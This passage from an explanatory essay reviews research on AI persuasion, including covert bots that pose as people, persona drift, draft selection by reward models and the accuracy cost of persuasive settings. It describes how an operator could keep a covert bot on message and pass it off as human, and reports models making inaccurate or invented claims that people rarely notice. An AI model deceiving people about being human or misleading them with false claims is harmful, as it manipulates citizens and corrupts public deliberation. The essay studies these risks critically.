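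In Jones and colleagues' four experiments, which used first GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5, models conceded in 4.0% of conversations. All but one of the 119 concessions came when the model had to defend a false answer, and nearly half came from a single question, which asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and a model that had to argue for day 5 soon had difficulty defending it. Few political positions can be disproved so conclusively, so a bot assigned to oppose a wind farm, for example, should be less likely to concede.

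Operators need to word their instructions with some care to make a model disagree with users or hold its position. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) lengthened its chatbot's instructions for disagreeing with users because the model was otherwise too accommodating. The prompt for debaters in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) includes the line "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your stance."

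Giving a model a persona seems to affect its starting position more than how easily users can sway it. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) assigned left-wing, centrist and right-wing personas to five models, then had users with different political views address them. The persona explained between 11% and 25% of the variation in where a model stood, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's opinion or identity moved it. These were single replies, so they don't show what would happen in a long argument. But they suggest that a bot told only to play an electrician with conservative views will start out conservative and be swayed about as easily as any other bot.

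Personas also weaken over long dialogues. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models grew less like their assigned characters and more like the same models with no character assigned. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds. They suggest that the system prompt has less influence on each new message because it stays the same length while the conversation grows. Some models barely adopt a role to begin with. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), where AI agents drafted constitutions, the agent assigned the role of "Hegemon" was supposed to dissent. It voted against provisions 94% of the time when it ran on a model from Z.ai and never when it ran on one from Mistral.

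Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, came closer to testing how a stubborn opponent responds to rebuttals. They had one copy of a Qwen model defend a position for ten rounds against another copy. The defender abandoned its position more often as the rounds went on, especially when the rebuttals drew on invented personal experience. But its instructions allowed it to reconsider, and a propagandist would presumably leave out that permission.

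An operator can easily counter a model's drift from its assigned opinion. The software in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) restated each agent's opinion before every post, which kept the instruction close to the latest messages. An operator could also keep exchanges short, since models changed position more often the longer the pressure lasted.

A friendly reply is poor evidence that a bot is changing its position. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied 616 people, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. In two conditions, the researchers instructed the model to keep to one side if it could. It nearly always softened its disagreement so much that it hardly seemed to challenge the other person, yet people's opinions shifted towards the side it had been given. Jones and colleagues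 found that their models were more likely to acknowledge the other person's point ("I get why you'd think that, but...") when arguing for a false answer. A bot posing as an electrician can therefore concede that farms need the rent and look open-minded, while its operator gives up almost nothing.

Harari's claim that arguing with a bot is pointless is too strong for bots in general, because people can change what many of them say, sometimes without any argument. The claim is close to true of a current model with firm instructions. Even when such a model departs from those instructions, the operator still has the same aim in the next thread.

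### What the person loses

A person who argues with a model loses time, and the exchange is unequal because the model writes much faster and can argue with many people at once.

She also loses the chance to spend that time on someone she could persuade. How much this matters depends on the share of bots among those who answer her, which can be far higher than their share of accounts. If 5% of accounts are bots and each bot posts 20 times as many replies as a person, the share of replies that come from bots is:

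(5 × 20) / (5 × 20 + 95 × 1) ≈ 51%

Suppose bots make up 5% of the accounts in a debate but post about half of the replies. If a person answered replies at random, about half of her effort would go to bots, which have no vote to change. If bots were only as active as people, 5% of her effort would go to them, and the loss would hardly matter.

Even an exchange that takes only a minute involves another loss. Deliberative theories of democracy hold that collective decisions gain legitimacy when citizens have exchanged reasons about them. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson's *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) centers this exchange on reciprocity, the principle that citizens who disagree owe each other reasons the other side could accept. Jürgen Habermas likewise wanted participants to yield only to the better argument. Both accounts assume that each side might, in principle, change its mind.

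The argument from reciprocity applies this to covert bots. The neighbour explains her reasons carefully, and is prepared to weigh the electrician's, because she thinks he will weigh hers. But the electrician is a bot, and nothing she writes can alter its instructions. She can't know this while she thinks it is a person.

An AI system that passes as human asks people what they think and then pretends to consider the answer. A campaign leaflet doesn't do this, which is why it can ignore replies without wronging its readers. The argument that the system wrongs people is weaker if its operator reads the threads and would change course after a good reply. A person's reasons would then reach someone who could act on them, though she would still be mistaken about who that was.

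A sycophantic bot with no assigned side also fails the test, because reciprocity requires openness to reasons. Such a bot changes its position easily, even when a user only asks "Are you sure?" and offers no reason.

### Reasons to answer anyway

Paid trolls and stubborn people rarely change their minds in an online argument, and trolls closely resemble bots because someone else has chosen what they argue. Unlike a bot, however, a troll can come to doubt the job, quit or talk to a journalist, and every extra hour of trolling costs the employer wages. Even the people clearly instructed to persuade in Jones and colleagues' experiment sometimes gave in when GPT-5 did not.

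Stubborn people differ from bots in that they have a vote and often a stake in the outcome, and they may change their minds months later without telling anyone. Their objections also show the neighbour what her real opponents care about, whereas the electrician's objections show her only what an operator expects, or a model predicts, will work.

A better reason to reply is that other people are reading. Leticia Bode and Emily Vraga tested this in *See Something, Say Something* (2018), using a simulated Facebook feed that contained a false story about the origin of the Zika outbreak. Some participants saw other users correct the story in the comments, while others saw a correction among Facebook's suggested articles. Both kinds reduced false beliefs among these onlookers to a similar degree. In a related experiment, *I Do Not Believe You* (2018), Vraga and Bode found that corrections from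 other users worked only when they came with a source.

These experiments measured factual beliefs about a disease soon after people had read the correction, so they don't show that a reply can change a bystander's opinion of a wind farm. They do support a short answer with a source when the electrician makes a checkable claim about turbine noise. If he writes that he can't sleep, the neighbour has no source to link to. A long exchange probably adds little for bystanders, and the bot can always reply again. Bystanders might learn something if the neighbour got the bot to contradict itself, but she could try all evening without success if the model is well instructed.

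Writing a reply can also help the neighbour understand her own position. She may not have worked out how much the farm depends on the rent until the electrician challenged her, and she keeps that insight even if the electrician is a bot. But a real opponent could also prompt it, and a bot with a fixed conclusion may keep her busy with whichever doubts serve its operator.

A reply can also bring the original post to more people. Many sites rank posts partly by how much response they expect them to get. In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, the predicted chance that a user would reply to a post counted 27 times as much as the predicted chance of a like. The site may have changed those weights since, but the trade-off is a general one. Suppose that replying increases a post's audience by a fraction k, that a fraction r of the audience reads the reply, and that the reply removes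 a fraction f of the post's effect on them. The total effect of the post, compared with what it would have been without the reply, is then:

(1 + k) × (1 − r × f)

If the audience grows by half, 60% of it reads the reply and the reply halves the post's effect on those people, the post's total effect is 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 times what it would have been without the reply. The reply has then slightly helped the electrician, even though it worked on most of those who saw the post. If the audience grew by only 30%, the result would be 0.91 and the reply would be worthwhile. The neighbour can't know these numbers for her own thread. She could avoid the problem by posting the noise measurements separately, but fewer of the electrician's readers would see them.

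## How a machine's messages are tuned to change opinions

An operator can tune a bot's messages before and during a conversation. Beforehand, the operator picks a model, writes its instructions, and may train it further on earlier conversations. During the conversation, the bot's software can choose each message from several drafts and add information about the reader to the model's context, which also includes the reader's replies as they arrive. Most of these methods require no knowledge of the reader, and in the largest experiments so far they had bigger effects than personalization, although Harari's warning was about a bot that gets to know someone.

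### Testing the methods against each other

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods in three experiments with British adults. Participants each rated a policy, such as reaching net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more, and wrote down their reasons. They then exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with one of 19 language models. The model was instructed to persuade them without mentioning that aim. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated the policy again afterwards. Most of the control group talked with a model about something harmless, such as cats or working from home.

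The experiments covered 707 policy positions and had 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so only 42,357 different people were involved. The consent form warned them that they might talk to an AI, so they were less deceived than someone who argues online with an AI that passes as human.

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned models, instructions and other settings at random, which let them estimate what each one added to the attitude shift:

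| What changed | Points added | Shift without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Choosing among drafts, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing among drafts, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Information about the reader | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The first row is a projection for models ten times the size of the largest available in early 2025. The other rows compare conditions the researchers tested.

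### The model and its instructions

Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were more persuasive. Among commercial models, size predicted persuasiveness poorly. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. The difference between the two GPT-4o versions must come from what OpenAI did after the initial training. Outsiders can't see what that was, and it may have had nothing to do with persuasion.

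Hackenburg and colleagues wrote eight versions of the instructions. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others described a strategy from research on persuasion, such as presenting facts and evidence, telling stories, or pointing out that other people already agree. "Deep canvassing" meant drawing out the person's views before arguing, and "moral reframing" meant tying the policy to values the person already held.

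The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the simple request. The next best added 1.4 points. Deep canvassing and moral reframing did worse than the simple request, even though both are meant to fit the argument to the person. The most likely explanation is the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes, which the next section examines.

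This ranking may not hold for a covert bot. Stories and sympathetic listening probably work better when they seem to come from a real person, such as the sleepless electrician, and the study's participants had reason to suspect they were talking to a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues limit their finding to how current models carry out these strategies, and deep canvassing has a record of success when humans do it.

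Models can also change what voters think of candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian election or the 2025 Polish election. More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. Likely Trump voters who talked for about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, but less than half the average shift on policies in the British experiments. Voters had presumably heard a great deal about both candidates already. They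 also knew that the model would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

### Copying successful conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to make models more persuasive by training them on conversations that had changed people's minds. To find these conversations, they predicted each participant's opinion after the conversation in the first experiment, using the policy, the person's starting opinion and the person's background. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained two open models on 9,270 of them. The gain in persuasiveness was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

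One conversation with one person is weak evidence of what works. People whose opinions moved unusually far may have had a persuasive opponent, but they may also have been in a generous mood or careless with the slider. A model trained to imitate those conversations would copy the opponent's messages whether or not they had caused the change. This is a guess at why the method failed, but it fits the better result of the next method, which also learned from failures.

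### Choosing among drafts

A reward model is a second model that scores a draft reply based on the conversation. The score can represent anything its builders have data on, such as politeness or correctness. In these experiments, it represented the predicted attitude shift.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict the final result of a conversation from a partial exchange. They used 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, including those that had not changed anyone's mind, and cut each one off after every round to create the partial exchanges. The model also had to predict the person's next message, whether the person had given the latest reply a thumbs up, and how the person would rate the conversation. These extra tasks were meant to stop it from learning quirks of the training data.

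In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 drafts of each message. The reward model scored them, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This did not require changing the persuading model's weights, so the method also worked with commercial models that the researchers could not retrain.

Selection added 2.3 points for the open models. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the smaller of the two, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can often run on a laptop. The commercial models gained nothing in the second experiment and 0.8 points in the third, for an average of 0.6.

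Some arithmetic shows why the gains differ. Suppose the true effects of n drafts on a reader follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a judge picks the draft with the highest score. The expected gain over sending a draft at random is:

gain = r × σ × e(n)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true effects, and e(n) is how far the best of n draws from a normal distribution is expected to lie above the average, in standard deviations:

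e(n) = ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

Here φ(z) is the density of the normal distribution at z, and Φ(z) is the chance that a draw falls below z. The best draft lies at z when one of the n drafts is there and the other n − 1 are lower. The integral averages z over all the best draft's possible positions. For 16 drafts, the result is about 1.77.

A perfect judge has r = 1 and gets the full 1.77 standard deviations. With an imperfect judge, a high score is partly luck. A draft that scores z standard deviations above the average has an expected true effect only r × z standard deviations above the average, so the gain is proportional to r. If the drafts' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, a perfect judge choosing from 16 drafts gains 3.5 points, and a judge with r = 0.3 gains 1.1.

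| Drafts | Gain with a perfect judge (r = 1) | Gain with r = 0.6 | Gain with r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 σ | 0.62 σ | 0.31 σ |
| 16 | 1.77 σ | 1.06 σ | 0.53 σ |
| 100 | 2.51 σ | 1.50 σ | 0.75 σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24 σ | 1.94 σ | 0.97 σ |

The benefit of each extra draft shrinks quickly. A judge with r = 0.6 gains more from 4 drafts than a judge with r = 0.3 gains from 16. With 16 drafts, the stronger judge gains more than the weaker one would from 1,000.

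The spread of the drafts matters just as much. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained little because their drafts were too alike, leaving the reward model less to choose between. The results of the third experiment are consistent with this. Choosing from 20 drafts, for which e(n) is 1.87, added 0.8 points. If a single message had produced that entire gain, r × σ would have been only 0.43 points, and it was probably lower because the software chose a message in every round.

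A reward model's overall accuracy can also make the relevant r look higher than it is. The model could predict attitude shifts quite well by identifying which people are easy to persuade, but that doesn't help it choose between 16 messages to the same person, where only the differences between the drafts matter.

### What a judge can learn from

A reward model can be no better than the record of success it learns from. The most direct record is what people say they think before and after a conversation. Even in an experiment this record is imperfect, since participants may give the answer they think the researchers want, and much of the change fades within months. The operator of a covert bot would struggle to collect it, because a bot posing as a retired electrician can't ask neighbours to rate a wind farm from 0 to 100 before and after a chat without raising suspicion.

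The nearest equivalent on a forum is a public admission, such as the "delta" that people who post an opinion on Reddit's ChangeMyView award to anyone who changes it. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) used an archive from before 2016 with 864,890 comments on social and political posts, of which 7,254, fewer than one in a hundred, counted as having earned a delta. All the deltas came from people who had asked to be challenged, and some may have been given for a small correction or out of politeness.

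Replies are far more common but hard to interpret. The neighbour's long answer about farm rents shows that the electrician's message engaged her, but she may support the turbines at least as much as before. Someone he has persuaded may stop writing. A model trained to get replies would probably learn to provoke people.

Votes mostly come from onlookers, who may have agreed with the message already. They also measure approval, and people can come to think better of a message without changing their attitude, according to earlier research cited in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. In Dönmez and Falenska's study, crowd workers compared comments that had earned a delta for changing the poster's mind with replies that older models, such as GPT-3.5, wrote to the same posts. In 83% of cases, they thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind, but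 nobody knows whether it would have. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like "I understand your perspective", which was rare in the successful human comments. A bot that learned from judgements like the crowd workers' would get better at sounding understanding.

Judges do not necessarily reward good arguments either. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examined 192 debates about British politics held by 13 students and nine versions of three language models. Readers of short excerpts ranked all nine versions above every student. Software also decided the debates by formal rules, under which a side lost if it conceded the other's claim or withdrew its own. Under those rules, the models did much worse and the students were competitive. Neither method measured whether anyone's opinion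 had changed.

An operator might want votes or donations more than changed opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured effects on both attitudes and actions, and the two can be uncorrelated, according to a summary in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). A reward model trained on attitude shifts might therefore select the wrong messages for an operator who wants people to act.

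All this makes transcripts valuable when the conversation's effect on opinion was measured. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that employs several of the researchers, does not allow them to share transcripts with third parties. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say this is because transcripts often contain personal data, and because those marked with persuasion outcomes could be used to train persuasive models. They published 24 examples, along with measurements computed from the rest.

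The policy protects against most individuals, but not against a government or a well-funded campaign. Participants in that study earned about £12 an hour, so paying for as many 15-minute conversations as the reward model was trained on would cost roughly £170,000.

### Information about the reader

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three forms of personalisation. In the first experiment, some models received the participant's initial rating and written reasons. In the second, the researchers trained models on conversations that included this information and the participant's age, education, party and other background. In the second and third experiments, they also gave this information to the reward model so that it could choose drafts for that participant. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points to an 8.5-point shift in opinion, and no form added more than one point.

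These figures don't fully resolve Harari's worry. The models without personal information could still read what participants wrote, and many participants presumably explained their views in the first few messages. The 0.4 points therefore measure the effect of giving a model personal information in addition to what it learns from the conversation.

Still, there is a good reason to expect a small gain. Personalisation helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose an argument about noise shifts farmers by 10 points and everyone else by 8, while an argument about land values shifts farmers by 12 and everyone else by 6. If one reader in ten is a farmer, sending the noise argument to everybody produces an average shift of 8.2 points:

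0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2

Sending farmers the argument about land values instead raises the average to 8.4, a gain of only 0.2. If the bot also mistakes one in ten of the other readers for farmers, it loses 2 points on each of them, which lowers the average by 0.18 and cancels almost all of the gain.

Other experiments have found larger benefits. In one part of *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024), people rated political messages as more persuasive when they matched their ideology, and were willing to give somewhat more money to politicians who used them. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) warned that automatically tailored advertisements could become a "manipulation machine" that needs no human input. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby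 and colleagues, 2025) found that messages fitted to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The best-known result in favour of personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a debate experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2025). According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. This doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the information, because GPT-4 might have outperformed them without it. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing the same model with and without the information, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

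The studies probably disagree partly because they compared different things, and partly because rating a message highly is not the same as changing one's mind. How well a message is matched to its reader may matter too. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first, and the paper suggests that messages and recipients were better matched in the second. In both studies, appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A covert bot that guesses what its readers are like from a few posts would sometimes make that mistake. It is still unclear why the results differ, but the largest direct comparison points to a small average benefit from personalisation.

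### Adapting as the conversation goes on

A bot can adapt its arguments to the person it is debating without a profile of them, because it can read their messages in the conversation and answer the objections they raise.

A conversation shifts attitudes more than a single message does. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a 200-word text by GPT-4.5 shifted attitudes by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 3.6 points more. For GPT-4o, the difference was 2.9 points. But a conversation lasts longer and contains far more text, so the model's adaptation to the participant may explain only part of the difference. Researchers could test this by showing some participants messages of the same length that a model had written for somebody else.

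Adapting a message to the person seems to contribute less than one might expect. Argyle and colleagues, in a much smaller study, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. In the British experiments, the two instructions that most required the model to fit its case to the person, deep canvassing and moral reframing, were less effective than giving it no strategy. Harari was right that a bot can use what people tell it, but so far having plenty to say seems to help a bot more than using that information.

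### More persuasive, less accurate

To check the models' claims, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract all 466,769 fact-checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). In total, 81% of the claims were rated above 50 and so counted as accurate.

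The settings that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop in both experiments that tested it. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. Choosing among drafts lowered the open models' share by 2 percentage points. The exception was training on successful conversations, which made the open models' claims more accurate but did not make the models more persuasive.

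Hackenburg and colleagues selected the 500 conversations that they expected, from the settings alone, to be the most persuasive. These conversations shifted attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the policy. The model made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16%. Participants in these conversations therefore read about seven inaccurate claims each, compared with about one in an average conversation.

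The evidence suggests that the falsehoods did not make the messages more persuasive. When the researchers instructed one model to make up evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth, its claims became slightly less accurate, but its effect on opinions did not increase. Across all the settings, inaccurate claims were not associated with larger shifts in opinion after accounting for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News for its article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The inaccuracies may arise because a model that has to keep producing evidence runs out of accurate facts.

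Telling a model to be truthful does not stop it from making inaccurate claims. In their commentary on Lin and colleagues' election experiments, which Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that the models spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". They attribute this to imbalances in the models' knowledge, which would leave one candidate's supporters with worse information than the other's. An operator who checked every claim and removed the false ones might lose little persuasive effect if enough true ones remained. But an operator who cares only about persuading people has no reason to make that effort.

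## How strong the persuasion is and how long it lasts

An average shift of 9 or 10 points doesn't show whether a machine argues better than a person, because the experiments behind that figure had no human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues added them in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments run from October 2025 to May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, which puts them closer to the neighbour's position, although she also doesn't know that anyone might be trying to persuade her.

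### Against practised persuaders

In the first three experiments, people rated one of ten British policy positions, argued about it by text and rated it again. The conversations had a median of six rounds and lasted 14 minutes. Each person's partner was either a human or one of six commercial models, all versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini or Grok. The team told the models to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in its earlier experiments. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something other than politics.

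The models' attitude shift averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments. No group of people came close:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their attitude shift | The AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

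The tournament put 1,154 online workers through four rounds, and the best then competed against the AI for bonuses. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions themselves, and each was paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The debaters trailed the AI by 4.6 points in an analysis that combines all three experiments, and by 6.0 points when compared only with the AI in the first experiment, where they competed.

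Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, in case the average hid a few people who were better than the AI. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. The models also won over more of the people who initially opposed the position. After talking to an AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

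Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with software built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more fact-checkable claims, but their 1.0-point gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from zero.

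The fourth experiment tested the canvassers on fundraising, their own line of work. Their firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and participants could give that charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, 18 canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that decisions about fractions of a pound say much about ordinary giving. The canvassers were also presumably more used to talking than typing. Still, the result shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond ratings on a scale to decisions about money.

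### Length and speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the models to human length and speed in the second experiment to find out how much these differences mattered.

Delaying a reply is easy, but models follow instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the instruction every day according to how far each model had strayed:

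next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. The restricted models ended up averaging 55 words and 92 seconds per reply.

When the models were restricted, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. The restricted models were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted ones and made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, but their ratings of how human the models seemed rose by 7.5 points.

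Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains most of the AI's advantage. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, it accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The comparison between coached debaters and restricted models fits this explanation less well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, so they must have made between four and five afterwards. The restricted models made more than twice as many but were only equally persuasive. Either the debaters' claims were better chosen, or something besides claims helped them persuade.

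These results suggest that a covert bot faces a trade-off between persuading people and passing as human, although this is an inference because the experiment didn't test a bot on a forum. A 300-word reply within a second would look odd from an account posing as a retired electrician. A bot that writes 50 words after a minute and a half should pass more easily but lose its lead over expert humans. It could still be about as persuasive as a champion debater with coaching, and roughly twice as persuasive as a random online worker. The operator can also run more copies of the bot than any campaign could hire champion debaters, because the software can write in other threads while one reply waits. The chatbots that some American campaigns now use to text voters can hold thousands of conversations in a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

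The trade-off may be milder on a forum than in a live chat. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so it doesn't show which of the two mattered. On a forum where people post several paragraphs and wait hours for a reply, a bot could write at length without arousing suspicion. Its human opponents would also have more time and could paste in prepared material, which the experiment prevented.

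Passing as human may make an AI less persuasive. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model wrote all the replies, but people who believed they were talking to a human argued back more and were persuaded less than people who believed they were talking to an AI. Many people assumed that an AI's position was fixed and saw little point in trying to change it. The finding may not apply to political debate, because the topics included whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and studies of AI labels on political messages have mostly found little effect.

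### Claims that nobody checks

People in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments barely noticed when their partner told them something false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to people feeling they had learned a lot. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

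Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese account of a feature in *Science*, describes an extreme case. A 45-year-old British woman completely opposed harsher penalties for peaceful protesters who block roads or energy sites. After she debated Claude, her support rose from 0 to 84.7 out of 100. Many of the claims Claude made to her were inaccurate or false.

Truth doesn't seem to give an AI much of an advantage in a one-to-one conversation either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models could shift belief substantially in both directions. But a later correction reversed the effect of the conversations that promoted a theory, and instructing the models to give only accurate information made those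 conversations much less effective. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

If the electrician invents a noise measurement in a private message, no bystander can correct it. The neighbour would have to suspect the figure herself, and participants in these experiments rarely became suspicious.

### Months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from all four experiments. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 participants rated their positions again five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

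More of the effect lasted in studies with shorter follow-ups. In earlier experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% remained after one month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested conversations about immigration policy. They measured a shift of 0.363 points on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and 0.206 points, or 57% of the original shift, five weeks later.

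These figures suggest that opinions don't fade at a steady rate. If 39% of an effect survived each month, the share left after ten months would be:

0.39¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

That is a hundredth of one percent, but about 14% (1.9 of 12.9 points) remained in the long follow-up. So most of the change seems to wear off within weeks, while a small part lasts much longer. The comparison is rough because it combines different experiments, and the 1.9 points could be anything from 0.4 to 3.3. Even a small lasting effect is hard to explain by politeness, though, because someone who moved the slider to please the researchers would have little reason to do so again ten months later.

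An operator who wants to win a vote can work around the decay by starting shortly before it. If the council decides on the wind farm next Thursday, the effect only has to last until then. A more patient operator could have the electrician post every week, but nobody has yet shown whether repeated arguments with an AI sustain the effect or add to it.

### Compared with campaign advertisements

Political campaigns already spend heavily on persuasion, so an AI system changes little unless it persuades people better than their current methods. Chen and colleagues found no such advantage in early 2025. In experiments with 10,417 Americans, conversations with two versions of Claude were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements.

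A year later, newer models were more persuasive than advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people, covering seven models. One topic was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A conversation with an AI raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. When the aim was to turn people against a higher minimum wage, the conversations moved 13.6% of people and the advertisement an estimated 5.9%. The second comparison is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers adapted a result from the 2025 study. These figures count people who changed sides, so they can't be compared with the 13.9 points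 on the 100-point scale.

In the later experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8.

The AI had more time to persuade people than the advertisements did, which may explain part of the difference. The advertisements ran for 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven rounds and more than 600 words from the AI. A campaign that could get voters to watch a ten-minute film might also do better.

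These experiments also cast some doubt on the idea that the number of claims alone determines how persuasive a model is. Instructing models to rely on information gave no overall advantage. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Shifts were larger in conversations where the model urged people to do something, such as call a representative, but not in those where it cited more sources and numbers. The urging may not be the cause, however, because it may be easier for a model to suggest action to someone who is already being persuaded.

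### From paid studies to real influence

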